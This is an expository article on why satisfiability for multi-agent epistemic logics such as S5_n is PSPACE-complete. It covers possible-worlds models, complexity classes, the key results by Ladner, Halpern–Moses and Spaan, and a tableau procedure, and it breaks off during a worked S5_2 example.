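# The PSPACE-completeness of multi-agent epistemic logic

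## What is a multi-agent epistemic logic, and what is there to compute?

Epistemic logic is the formal study of reasoning about knowledge. It adds an operator for knowing to propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". A multi-agent epistemic logic has one such operator for every agent, so its formulas can express what one agent knows about another's knowledge, for instance that Ann knows that Bob does not know p. The agents need not be people; in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) apply the framework to negotiators, communicating robots and even the wires and message buffers of a computer system.

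The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern subject to work by G.H. von Wright in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which explained knowledge in terms of possible worlds. Philosophers mostly considered a single knower and argued about which principles that knower's knowledge should obey. Computer scientists and economists later became interested in groups. A car seller, for example, has to consider what the buyer knows about the car's value, and also what the buyer knows about what the seller knows. Computer scientists also asked how much time or memory a machine needs to work out whether a set of such statements is consistent. For the standard logics with two or more agents, this problem is PSPACE-complete, a term that requires some background in both logic and computation.

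### Formulas and possible worlds

The language starts from basic facts, written p, q and so on, each either true or false. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") and, for every agent i, K_i φ ("agent i knows φ"). We can define "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) from "not" and "and". Since K_i φ is itself a formula, another operator can go in front of it. For example, if a is Ann and b is Bob, then K_a K_b p ∧ ¬K_b K_a K_b p means that Ann knows that Bob knows p, but Bob does not know that she knows this.

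Every knowledge operator K_i has a dual M_i, where M_i φ abbreviates ¬K_i ¬φ. It means that agent i considers φ possible, since i does not know φ to be false. "Bob does not know whether p" is written M_b p ∧ M_b ¬p. Richer languages also have operators for common knowledge in a group and for what its members would know if they pooled their information.

Two measures of a formula matter for everything that follows. Its length is the number of symbols in it, and its modal depth is the greatest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. Formulas of the same length can have different depths. By the definitions in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015), K_a(q ∧ K_b p) and K_a q ∧ K_b p both have length five, but the first has depth two and the second has depth one.

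What makes a formula true? Hintikka's idea was that an agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several possible situations is the actual one, and that the agent knows whatever holds in all of them. A possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, makes this exact. It consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic facts true at each world, and for every agent i a relation R_i between worlds. The relation holds from w to v when agent i, in world w, cannot rule out v; one then calls v accessible to i from w. "Not" and "and" work at each world as they do in propositional logic, and knowledge has this clause:

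K_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v accessible to i from w.

It follows that M_i φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at some world accessible to i from w.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. Ann has looked at it. Bob has not, but he watched her look. Let p be the fact that the coin shows heads. Two worlds are enough:

| World | The coin | Worlds Ann cannot rule out there | Worlds Bob cannot rule out there |
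|---|---|---|---|
| h | heads, so p is true | h | h and t |
| t | tails, so p is false | t | h and t |

Say that the coin in fact shows heads, so the actual world is h, and take three formulas there.

- K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p): Bob knows that Ann knows which side is up. Bob cannot rule out h or t, so the part in brackets has to hold at both. At h Ann's only accessible world is h, where p is true, so K_a p holds. At t her only accessible world is t, so K_a ¬p holds. The formula is true.
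- K_b K_a p: Bob knows that Ann knows the coin shows heads. This requires K_a p at both h and t, and at t it fails. The formula is false, although K_a p itself is true at h.
- K_b K_a ¬K_b p: Bob knows that Ann knows that he does not know p. Start from the inside. K_b p is false at h and at t, because from either world Bob can reach t. So ¬K_b p is true at both worlds, K_a ¬K_b p is true at both, and the whole formula is true.

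The model includes world t, even though Ann has ruled it out at h, because Bob has not ruled it out and Ann needs it to reason about him. Reasoning about other agents therefore makes models grow, since it brings in worlds that the reasoning agent knows are not actual.

Two worlds can have the same basic facts and differ in what the agents know, so a world can't be identified with its list of facts. Suppose we add a third world h′, in which the coin again shows heads but Bob has secretly peeked, and Ann cannot tell h from h′. Bob's only accessible world at h′ is h′ itself, so he knows p there, although he doesn't know it at h. Adding h′ also changes what Ann knows at h. K_a ¬K_b p is now false there, because she considers it possible that Bob has seen the coin. Fagin and colleagues use a model with the same structure, with the weather in San Francisco in place of the coin.

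### The axioms and the five standard logics

The clause for K_i leaves open which relations are allowed, and different choices give different notions of knowledge or belief. Logicians usually describe the choice by listing axioms. Each axiom in this table corresponds to a condition on every agent's relation.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ) | none |
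| Truth | K_i φ → φ | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| Consistency | ¬K_i(p ∧ ¬p) | serial: from every world at least one world is accessible |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | Euclidean: if u and v are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v |

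The truth axiom holds if the actual world is always among those an agent cannot rule out, because whatever holds in all of those worlds then holds in the actual one. Negative introspection follows from the Euclidean condition. Suppose that Bob does not know φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u accessible to him from w. Let v be any world accessible to him from w. By the Euclidean condition, u is also accessible from v, so Bob does not know φ at v either. Since this is true of every such v, Bob knows at w that he does not know φ.

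Distribution needs no condition because it follows from the truth clause alone. If φ → ψ and φ both hold at all the worlds an agent cannot rule out, then so does ψ. Knowledge generalisation, the rule that K_i φ is a law of the logic whenever φ is, also follows from the truth clause alone. Agents in possible-worlds models of this kind therefore know every logical consequence of what they know, whichever other axioms we adopt.

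The five logics in standard use share the tautologies of propositional logic, the distribution axiom, modus ponens and knowledge generalisation, and differ in which further axioms they add. The subscript n in their names is the number of agents.

| Logic | Axioms added to distribution | Its models |
|---|---|---|
| K_n | none | all models |
| T_n | truth | reflexive |
| S4_n | truth, positive introspection | reflexive and transitive |
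| S5_n | truth, positive and negative introspection | reflexive, symmetric and transitive |
| KD45_n | consistency, positive and negative introspection | serial, transitive and Euclidean |

In S5_n, each agent's relation is an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same cell. The S5_n row omits the Euclidean condition because a relation is an equivalence relation exactly when it is reflexive and Euclidean. If v is accessible from w, then, since w is accessible from itself, the Euclidean condition makes w accessible from v. This property is called symmetry, and applying the Euclidean condition once more gives transitivity.

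Fagin and colleagues prove that a formula is derivable in one of these systems exactly when it is true at every world of every model in the matching row. One can therefore think of S5_n as a list of axioms or as a class of models, and the models are usually more convenient for questions of complexity. However, a single model can satisfy all the axioms without meeting the conditions that define the class. Fagin and colleagues give an example with one agent and two worlds, s and t, that have identical facts, where only t is accessible from either world. World s is not accessible from itself, yet every axiom of S5 is true in the model because every formula has the same truth value at s and t.

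Fagin and colleagues deny that there is one true notion of knowledge, and choose a logic to suit the application. S5_n suits cases where what an agent considers possible depends only on the information the agent has, such as the cards in a player's hand. The coin model is an S5_2 model. KD45_n, in which the truth axiom fails, is the usual logic of belief. Fagin and colleagues imagine a father, Fred, who refuses to consider that his son might be taking drugs. If the son is taking them, the actual world is not among those Fred considers possible, and what Fred would call knowledge is a false belief. The most disputed axiom is negative introspection. van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that many of their readers will not know what Moore's paradox is, and ask whether such a reader knew, before opening the book, that she did not know it. S4_n suits those who find that objection convincing and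 accept the rest of S5_n.

### Four problems for a computer

Evaluating the three formulas about the coin was an instance of model checking, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true at a given world in a given model. The model already includes the possible worlds, so we only have to apply the truth clauses.

Often we have no model, only some statements about who knows what, and we want to know whether they can all be true together. The satisfiability problem is to decide, given a formula φ, whether φ is true at some world in some model of the chosen logic. For example, K_b p ∧ ¬K_a p is satisfiable in S5_2, since Bob may have seen the coin when Ann has not. The formula K_b p ∧ K_a ¬p is unsatisfiable in S5_2, because p would have to be both true and false at the actual world. It is satisfiable in KD45_2, because two people can hold opposite beliefs.

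A formula is valid in a logic if it is true at every world of every model of that logic. So φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable, and we can decide either property of φ by testing ¬φ for the other and reversing the answer.

Entailment asks whether a conclusion follows from premises. The premises γ entail φ if φ is true at every world, of every model of the logic, at which γ is true. This too comes down to satisfiability, because the entailment holds exactly when γ ∧ ¬φ is not satisfiable. Take the question whether Bob's information implies that Ann knows p. Let Bob's information be, to begin with, only that Ann has looked: K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p). To test whether this entails K_a p, conjoin it with the negation of the conclusion and ask whether

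K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) ∧ ¬K_a p

is satisfiable in S5_2. It is, at world t of the coin model. So the answer is no: Ann may have seen tails.

Now let somebody reliable tell Bob that the coin shows heads. The formula to test becomes

K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) ∧ K_b p ∧ ¬K_a p.

Suppose the formula were true at some world w. What Bob knows is true, so at w the coin shows heads and Ann knows which side is up. By the last conjunct she does not know that it is heads, so she must know that it is tails. Then the coin shows tails at w, a contradiction. So no world in any model satisfies the formula, and Bob's information does imply that Ann knows p. The argument uses only the truth axiom, so it also holds in T_2 and S4_2. It fails in KD45_2, where Bob may be mistaken about the coin, about Ann, or about both, so the answer to the same English question can depend on the logic.

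Marx, in *Complexity of Modal Logic*, distinguishes local consequence, the notion just defined, from global consequence, where the premises have to hold at every world of the model. The literature does not always keep the two apart. World h of the coin model shows that p does not locally entail K_b p, but p does globally entail K_b p, because if p holds at every world, it holds at every world Bob cannot rule out. With finitely many premises, local consequence reduces to validity as above, but that reduction does not work for global consequence. "Entailment" without qualification will mean local consequence.

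A computer can test satisfiability, even though there are infinitely many models and some are infinitely large, because it only needs to consider models up to a certain size. van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that a satisfiable formula of length m is true at some world of a model with at most 2^m worlds. To get this bound, one merges worlds that agree on every part of the formula. There are at most m parts, so there are at most 2^m patterns of true and false. One could in principle search all models up to that size. But for a formula of length 100 the bound is about 10^30 worlds, so a program that writes out the whole model is impractical in the worst case, and it matters how much better one can do.

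### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the worst-case time or memory an algorithm needs grows with the length n of its input. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial, while growth like 2^n is called exponential and soon makes a computation infeasible on any machine. The results on epistemic logic use only five classes of yes-or-no problems.

P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. It is the usual, rather rough, stand-in for "feasible".

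NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. The classic example is satisfiability for propositional logic. The certificate is an assignment of true and false to the formula's basic facts that makes the formula true, and it can be checked quickly even when it is hard to find. co-NP is the class of problems whose no-answers have such certificates. Propositional validity is in co-NP because a single assignment that makes a formula false shows that the formula is not valid.

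PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Memory, unlike time, can be reused. An algorithm can therefore solve an NP problem in polynomial memory by trying the possible certificates one at a time and erasing each before writing the next. This may take exponential time, but it needs only enough memory for one certificate and its check. If a problem is in PSPACE, so is its complement, because an algorithm can reverse its final answer. So if satisfiability for a logic is PSPACE-complete, validity is too. For propositional logic, satisfiability is in NP and validity is in co-NP, and most researchers believe these classes are different.

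EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, which is 2 raised to some polynomial in the input length. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME. A computation with m bits of memory has roughly 2^m possible configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one, so any computation that halts does so within exponentially many steps.

Problems are compared using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any input for A into an input for B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Propositional satisfiability is NP-complete. It reduces to satisfiability in any of the five epistemic logics without changing the input, because a propositional formula is already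 an epistemic formula, one that contains no K. Epistemic satisfiability is therefore NP-hard, even for one agent. The remaining question is how much complexity the knowledge operators add.

The classes satisfy P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, and co-NP also lies between P and PSPACE. Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one of the three inclusions must be strict, but nobody has proved which.

The most famous of the open links is whether P equals NP. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that propositional satisfiability takes exponential time even with only three literals in each clause. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes the refutation as an important step towards settling whether P equals NP. The question remains open because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far from polynomial.

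Proving that P differs from PSPACE should be easier than proving that P differs from NP, since the second result would imply the first, but nobody has proved either. In early 2025, Aaronson's *Ryan Williams strikes again* reported Williams's proof that any computation taking t steps on a standard machine can be done in memory close to the square root of t. It follows that some problems solvable in linear memory need nearly quadratic time. Separating P from PSPACE requires a gap wider than every polynomial. According to Aaronson, applying the argument repeatedly to raise the exponent would achieve this, but nobody had managed to do so.

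The claim that a PSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm therefore depends on the assumption that P and PSPACE differ. If one such problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in PSPACE would have one, and P, NP and PSPACE would be the same class. Almost nobody expects this, but it has not been proved impossible.

### Quantified Boolean formulas

Hardness proofs for epistemic logic usually start from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) is true. A QBF is a propositional formula with one quantifier in front for each variable, either ∀x ("for both values of x") or ∃x ("for at least one value of x").

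We can read a quantified Boolean formula as a game between two players, who go through its quantified variables from left to right. The ∃-player picks true or false for each variable with an ∃, and the ∀-player for each variable with a ∀. Both see all earlier choices. When every variable has a value, the ∃-player wins if the propositional formula is true, and otherwise the ∀-player wins. The quantified formula is true exactly when the ∃-player can win however the ∀-player plays.

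The formula ∀x ∃y (x ↔ y), where x ↔ y means that x and y have the same value, is true. The ∀-player moves first and picks a value for x, and the ∃-player can always copy it. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x (x ↔ y), which is false because the ∃-player must now choose y first, and the ∀-player can then pick the opposite value for x.

Propositional satisfiability is the special case of QBF in which every quantifier is ∃. One player then makes every move, so a single list of moves is a certificate. When the quantifiers alternate, a certificate would have to be a strategy with a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the ∀-player has n moves, the strategy must cover 2^n lines of play, and nobody knows how, in general, to compress it into something short and quick to check. This is the main intuition for thinking that QBF is outside NP.

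An algorithm can decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true using polynomial memory. It sets the first variable to true and evaluates the rest of the formula the same way. It records the answer, which takes one bit, erases its working, and repeats with the variable set to false. The formula is true if at least one answer is yes when the variable is quantified by ∃, or if both are yes when it is quantified by ∀. At any moment the algorithm stores one value and at most one recorded answer for each variable, although it may eventually try all of the exponentially many assignments.

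The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowledge operators quantify over worlds. K_i φ is true at a world when φ holds in every world accessible from it to agent i, and the dual, M_i φ, is true when φ holds in at least one. With a for Ann and b for Bob, K_a M_b K_a p is true at w when, for every world v that Ann cannot rule out at w, there is some world u that Bob cannot rule out at v, such that p holds in every world Ann cannot rule out at u.

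## What has been proved about the difficulty, and by whom?

Richard Ladner made this likeness between knowledge operators and quantifiers precise in 1977, in *The Computational Complexity of Provability in Systems of Modal Propositional Logic*. The paper is not about knowledge. Its logics have a single operator, usually read "necessarily", but they obey the same axioms as the one-agent logics K_1, T_1, S4_1 and S5_1. Ladner proved the following:

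- Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for K_1, T_1 and S4_1.
- It is PSPACE-hard for every logic between K_1 and S4_1.
- It is NP-complete for S5_1.

As the title suggests, Ladner worked with provability rather than satisfiability. The choice matters only for S5_1, where provability is co-NP-complete.

A logic lies between K_1 and S4_1 if it includes every theorem of K_1 and all its theorems are theorems of S4_1. T_1 is an example. Another is the logic of an agent whose beliefs are consistent and positively introspective but may be false, since the axioms for consistency and positive introspection both hold in S4_1. The result for the whole range is only a lower bound, so some logics in it could be harder than PSPACE.

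Adding negative introspection to S4_1 gives S5_1, so the extra axiom makes the problem easier (if NP and PSPACE differ). This can happen because an axiom rules out models, and the remaining models may be simpler to search. In S5_1, every satisfiable formula of length m has a model with at most m worlds, which is small enough to serve as a certificate.

Satisfiability can be NP-complete without full negative introspection. Spaan (1993), in *Complexity of Modal Logics*, proved that it is NP-complete for every extension of S4.3. The models of S4.3 are the models of S4_1 in which, whenever two worlds are accessible from a third, at least one of the two is accessible from the other. S5_1 extends S4.3, but in S4.3 an agent can fail to know something without knowing that it doesn't know it.

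Even in S4_1, where deciding whether φ could be true is PSPACE-complete, deciding whether Ann could know φ is NP-complete. This follows because K_a φ is satisfiable in S4_1 exactly when it is satisfiable in S5_1, which Fagin and colleagues set as an exercise. One direction is immediate, because every S5_1 model is an S4_1 model. For the other, suppose K_a φ is true at a world w of a finite S4_1 model. Because the model is finite, some world t accessible from w is itself accessible from every world that is accessible from t. The worlds accessible from t are then all accessible from one another, so on their own they form an S5_1 model. They are also accessible from w, so φ is true at all of them, and K_a φ is true in the smaller model.

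### The theorem for several agents

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses took up the question for groups of agents. They presented a first version at the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, as Halpern and Moses (1985), in *A Guide to the Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, and their full paper of 1992 examines how the difficulty depends on the axioms and on the choice of operators. Their main results on complexity are these:

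- For K_n, T_n and S4_n, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for every number of agents n ≥ 1.
- For S5_n and KD45_n, it is PSPACE-complete for every n ≥ 2.
- For S5_1 and KD45_1, it is NP-complete.

Fagin and colleagues cite the 1992 paper for the multi-agent results, but Spaan credits the 1985 draft with the result for two S5 agents, so 1985 is the better date for the theorem.

Part of the theorem follows from Ladner's work. If a formula that mentions only Ann is true in a one-agent model, we can add Bob to the model by making each world accessible to him only from itself. This relation meets the conditions of all five logics and does not affect the truth of the formula. One-agent satisfiability therefore reduces to n-agent satisfiability without any change to the formula, and K_n, T_n and S4_n are PSPACE-hard because K_1, T_1 and S4_1 are.

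The same reduction gives only NP-hardness for S5_n. Halpern and Moses had to prove separately that two S5 agents, or two KD45 agents, are enough to encode quantified Boolean formulas. They also showed that polynomial memory is enough for any number of agents. Fagin and colleagues note that the bound of 2^m worlds per model gives a much weaker result. Guessing and checking a model of that size takes nondeterministic exponential time, and the corresponding class, NEXPTIME, contains EXPTIME and therefore PSPACE.

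In the standard textbook, Fagin and colleagues give a full proof that S5_1 is NP-complete and leave the proof for KD45_1 as an exercise. They omit the PSPACE proofs as too technical for the book and refer readers to the 1992 paper.

### Adding knowledge that belongs to a group

The results so far are for a language with only the operators K_i. Halpern and Moses also considered two operators for groups. Distributed knowledge, D_G φ, holds at a world if φ is true at every world that no member of the group G can rule out. If Ann knows p and Bob knows that p implies q, they have distributed knowledge of q, even if neither knows q. Common knowledge, C_G φ, holds at a world if φ is true at every world reachable in one or more steps, where each step goes to a world that some member of G cannot rule out. In the original coin model, it is common knowledge that Ann knows which side is up.

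| Logic | Agents | Satisfiability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_n, T_n, S4_n | one or more | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| S5_n, KD45_n | one | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| S5_n, KD45_n | two or more | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any of the five with distributed knowledge | any number | as without it | as without it |
| K_n, T_n with common knowledge | one or more | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
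| S4_n with common knowledge | one | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| S5_n, KD45_n with common knowledge | one | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| S4_n, S5_n, KD45_n with common knowledge | two or more | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Satisfiability and validity become PSPACE-complete with several agents for S5_n and KD45_n, but they are already PSPACE-complete with one agent for K, T and S4. The common summary "multi-agent epistemic logics are PSPACE-complete" can therefore wrongly suggest that the difficulty always comes from having several agents. Model checking takes only polynomial time for all five logics, even with group operators, when the full model is given as input.

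With common knowledge, multi-agent epistemic logic is EXPTIME-complete, so it is not PSPACE-complete unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal. Because P is known to differ from EXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXPTIME-complete problem. The same conclusion for a PSPACE-complete problem depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

According to Fagin and colleagues, the bounds for common knowledge rest on similar results for propositional dynamic logic, which is used to reason about computer programs. This logic has formulas that mean "φ holds after every run of program α", and α can consist of repeating another program any number of times. Common knowledge repeats "everyone knows" in much the same way. In 1979 Fischer and Ladner proved that satisfiability for propositional dynamic logic is EXPTIME-hard, and Pratt proved the matching upper bound.

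With only one agent, common knowledge adds nothing to S4, S5 or KD45, but it does add something to K and T. van Ditmarsch and colleagues correctly state, in agreement with Fagin and colleagues, that the EXPTIME result holds for K and T from one agent on. They then remark that common knowledge adds nothing when there is only one agent, which holds only for the other three logics. With one agent, common knowledge of φ means that the agent knows φ, knows that it knows φ, and so on. In S4_1, S5_1 and KD45_1, all of this follows from K_a φ by positive introspection, so the common knowledge operator is equivalent to K_a.

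K_1 and T_1 lack positive introspection, so "common knowledge" can differ from knowledge even when Ann is the only member of the group. For example, consider a T_1 model with worlds w, v and u, in which every world is accessible from itself, v is accessible from w, and u is accessible from v but not from w. If p is true at w and v but false at u, then K_a p is true at w. But Ann does not know at w that she knows p, because she cannot rule out v, where she does not know p. So p is not common knowledge at w. The common knowledge operator covers worlds arbitrarily many steps away, which K_a alone cannot do, and this is enough for EXPTIME-hardness.

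### Is the jump peculiar to S5?

Spaan studied how combining single-agent logics affects complexity in general. She combined them by taking their join, which keeps each agent's axioms and adds none that link the agents. Joining two copies of S5_1 gives S5_2, and satisfiability goes from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Joining two copies of K_1 gives K_2, and satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete.

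Spaan found that, under mild conditions, combining one-agent logics that are easier than PSPACE-complete has only a few possible outcomes. If all but one of the agents are trivial, meaning that they never consider any world possible except perhaps the actual one, the combined problem is no harder than the remaining agent's problem. Otherwise it is either PSPACE-hard or in NP. It is in NP, for example, if every agent considers at most one world possible at a time. Such agents have a definite opinion about everything, right or wrong, and each chain of operators in a formula leads to at most one world, so there are few worlds to check. Two agents who can be uncertain in the ordinary way, as in S5, are enough for PSPACE-hardness.

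Spaan has a similar classification for joins with common knowledge. When each agent's relation is an equivalence relation, the problem is EXPTIME-hard if one agent can be unable to tell three worlds apart and another agent two, or if three agents can each be unable to tell two apart. The EXPTIME result for S5_n therefore does not depend on agents being unable to distinguish many worlds. The problem is PSPACE-complete if there are only two agents and neither ever confuses more than two worlds.

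Spaan shows that adding an operator to a logic can raise its complexity much further than from PSPACE to EXPTIME. Her example is a logic whose only model structure is an infinite grid, where each point has one successor to the right and one above. Satisfiability for this logic is NP-complete, because a formula of modal depth k depends only on points within k steps. Adding an operator for "true everywhere in the model" makes satisfiability undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it, because formulas can then describe tilings of the entire grid.

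Vardi (1989), in *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, varied the agents' reasoning ability instead. He used a semantics due to Richard Montague and Dana Scott, in which an agent can know φ and know ψ without knowing φ ∧ ψ. Under the assumptions he considered, the complexity was always in NP or PSPACE, and the ability to combine separate items of knowledge raised it from NP to PSPACE. This helps explain why K_1 is already hard, since the distribution axiom and knowledge generalisation give every agent that ability. It can't be the whole explanation for S5, because a single S5 agent has the same ability, yet satisfiability for single-agent S5 is still in NP.

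The difference in complexity between one agent and two also appears when truth comes in degrees. In Gödel logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two statements' values, and "φ or ψ" has the larger. Validity in an epistemic Gödel logic from 2025 is co-NP-complete with one agent and PSPACE-complete with two or more, just as in S5_n.

### The same theorem in description logic

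K_n also has a second life in a field that has little to do with knowledge in the philosopher's sense. Description logics are languages for defining categories, and people use them to build medical terminologies and other large classifications. The basic one, ALC, builds complex concepts out of simple ones and out of relations called roles. The concept

Person ⊓ ∀hasChild.Doctor

describes people all of whose children are doctors. To turn it into an epistemic formula, read individuals as worlds, simple concepts as basic facts, and the role hasChild as an agent's accessibility relation. The result is p ∧ K_c d, where p stands for being a person, d for being a doctor, and c for the "agent" whose accessible worlds are one's children.

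Klaus Schild pointed out in 1991 that this translation works for all of ALC. ALC is therefore K_n in a different notation, with one agent for each role, and a concept can have an instance exactly when the corresponding formula is satisfiable in K_n. Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka had already shown directly that deciding whether an ALC concept can have an instance is PSPACE-complete, but Schild's observation meant that this also followed from the modal result. Schild also used the correspondence to transfer results for richer languages, including propositional dynamic logic.

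ALC corresponds to K_n, not S5_n. S5 requires each agent's relation to be reflexive, but an ALC role such as hasChild is not, because nobody is their own child. ALC is also PSPACE-complete with a single role, so it has no direct counterpart to the jump in complexity from one S5 agent to two.

Practical classifications also contain general rules, such as "every surgeon is a doctor", that must hold for every individual. In epistemic terms, these rules are premises true at every world, so drawing conclusions from them means reasoning about global consequence. Drawing conclusions from arbitrary rules of this kind is EXPTIME-complete in ALC, and by the translation so is global consequence in K_n.

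## Why is polynomial memory enough, and when does it stop being enough?

Some short formulas are true only in models with exponentially many worlds, so a program that writes out a whole model cannot keep to polynomial memory. Ladner's algorithm, which Halpern and Moses extended to several agents, is a tableau procedure, meaning a systematic search for a model. It describes one world, works out which other worlds that one requires, and tests them one at a time, erasing each before it starts the next, so it never holds the whole model.

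### The recursive procedure

The simplest case is K_n, which puts no conditions on the accessibility relations. The procedure takes a set Γ of formulas and decides whether they can all be true at one world. To test a formula φ, we run the procedure on {φ}.

```
SAT(Γ)
1. Choose true or false for every subformula of the formulas in Γ.
2. Answer no if some formula in Γ has the value false,
   or if the values violate the rules for "not" and "and".
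3. For every agent i and every K_i ψ with the value false:
      let Δ = {¬ψ} together with every χ for which K_i χ has the value true
      run SAT(Δ), and answer no if it answers no
      erase Δ and all the working for it
4. Answer yes.
```

We call Δ the witness set for K_i ψ. If Ann does not know ψ, there must be a world she cannot rule out where ψ is false. Everything she does know must be true at that world, and K_n places no other conditions on it. Formulas K_i χ with the value true never require a new world and only restrict the worlds that other formulas require.

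Some choices in step 1 can lead to no even when Γ is satisfiable, so the procedure accepts Γ if at least one series of choices leads to yes. To check that this is correct, suppose first that all of Γ is true at a world w of some model. The procedure can then choose the values that the subformulas have at w. Whenever K_i ψ is false at w, ψ is false at some world v that agent i considers possible at w, and everything i knows at w is true at v. So every formula in the witness set is true at v, and the same argument applies to the call on that set.

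For the other direction, suppose that some series of choices makes the procedure answer yes. We can then build a model with one world for each set the procedure tested along the way, giving the basic facts the values chosen there. Whenever a world needed a witness for agent i, we make that witness accessible to i from that world. Every K_i ψ assigned false at a world is false there, because ψ is false at its witness. Every K_i χ assigned true is true, because the procedure put χ into each witness set for i. The worlds form a tree with Γ true at its root.

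A formula of length m has at most m subformulas, so the choices at one world take at most m bits of memory. Storing which witness the procedure is working on takes a few bits more. The formulas in a witness set come from inside a knowledge operator, so each nested call works on formulas of smaller modal depth. If φ has depth d, at most d + 1 calls are open at once. The memory holds only the branch from the root to the current world, even if the whole tree is enormous. The total is therefore about m(d + 1) bits, which is at most about m² because d is less than m. For a formula of length 100 and depth 10, the total is about 1,100 bits, whereas the bound on the size of the model was about 10^30 worlds.

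The procedure saves memory by taking more time. There can be 2^m ways to choose the values at one world, each with up to m witness sets to test, and the search repeats at every level below. It therefore takes at most roughly (m · 2^m)^(d+1) steps.

A real computer cannot make lucky choices, but it can try all 2^m choices in turn, as it can with the certificates for an NP problem. The current choice records how far the search has gone, so the search needs no extra memory. The procedure then closely resembles the evaluation of a quantified Boolean formula. Step 1 needs at least one choice that works, as ∃ does, and step 3 needs every witness set to pass, as ∀ does.

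### When agents know what they know

The other logics add conditions on the relations, and the procedure has to account for them. For T_n, step 2 needs only one extra check, that χ is assigned true whenever K_i χ is.

The check for S5_n is the same, except that the witness sets contain different formulas. Agent i knows the same things at every world in one of i's cells. The witness set for K_i ψ therefore contains ¬ψ, every K_i χ assigned true, and ¬K_i χ for every K_i χ assigned false. These K_i formulas keep their full modal depth, so the earlier argument that the recursion stops no longer applies.

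The procedure terminates for a different reason. When it enters a world through agent i, that world needs no further witnesses for i, because it lies in the same cell as the previous world, where a witness is already required for everything i does not know. Only the other agents' formulas can require new worlds, and these occur inside the K_i formulas that the procedure passed on, so they are at least one level shallower. The depth therefore falls by at least one each time the agent changes, and a branch again has at most d + 1 worlds.

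With only one agent, the search can never switch agents, so it ends once the root has its witnesses. The resulting model has at most one world per subformula in addition to the root. The same procedure therefore produces the small models used to prove that S5_1 satisfiability is in NP.

The procedure for KD45_n is much the same, but beliefs may be false, so it drops the extra check at the starting world and puts both χ and K_i χ into the witness set. It must also test one accessible world for any agent who has no false K_i formula, because in KD45_n every agent considers some world possible.

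S4_n is harder to handle because an agent knows what it knows but may not know what it does not know. The witness set contains ¬ψ and every K_i χ with the value true, but no formulas of the form ¬K_i χ. A world entered through agent i may therefore need further witnesses for i, and the search can go on forever. For example, K_a(M_a p ∧ M_a ¬p) means that Ann knows that she considers both p and ¬p possible. This formula carries over to the witness for p, which then needs a witness for ¬p. The formula carries over to that witness too, which then needs a witness for p, and so on.

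The remedy is a loop check. If the procedure is about to build a witness set it has already built in the current run of steps by the same agent, it links back to the earlier world instead. In the example, this leaves two worlds, one with p and one without, each accessible to Ann from the other. Linking back is safe because the earlier world satisfies everything the new one would have to satisfy.

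The loop check also keeps the memory polynomial. During a run of steps by agent i, the set of true K_i formulas can only grow, at most m times. While it stays the same, there are at most m different witness sets, one for each ψ. After about m² steps, the procedure must therefore either repeat a witness set or change agent, and each change of agent again reduces the remaining depth. This rough count gives about m³ worlds on a branch and m⁴ bits in total, a larger bound than for K_n but still polynomial.

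### Two formulas in S5_2

Let agent 1 be Ann and agent 2 be Bob, and take the formula K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 K_2 p, which means that Ann knows p but does not know that Bob knows it. At the starting world, K_1 p must be true and K_1 K_2 p must be false. The extra check requires p to be true there too. K_2 p can be either true or false, so suppose the procedure chooses true, meaning that Bob knows p.

| World | Entered through | p | K_2 p | K_1 p | K_1 K_2 p | Formula that needs a witness |
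|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | start | true | true | true | false | K_1 K_2 p |
| w₁ | Ann | true | false | true | false | K_2 p |
| w₂ | Bob | false | false | no longer relevant | no longer relevant | none |

Ann's formula K_1 K_2 p is still false at w₁, but it needs no new world, because w₁ is in the same cell as w₀ and is itself the witness. Bob's formula does need a new world, w₂. Nothing is left to do there, so the answer is yes.

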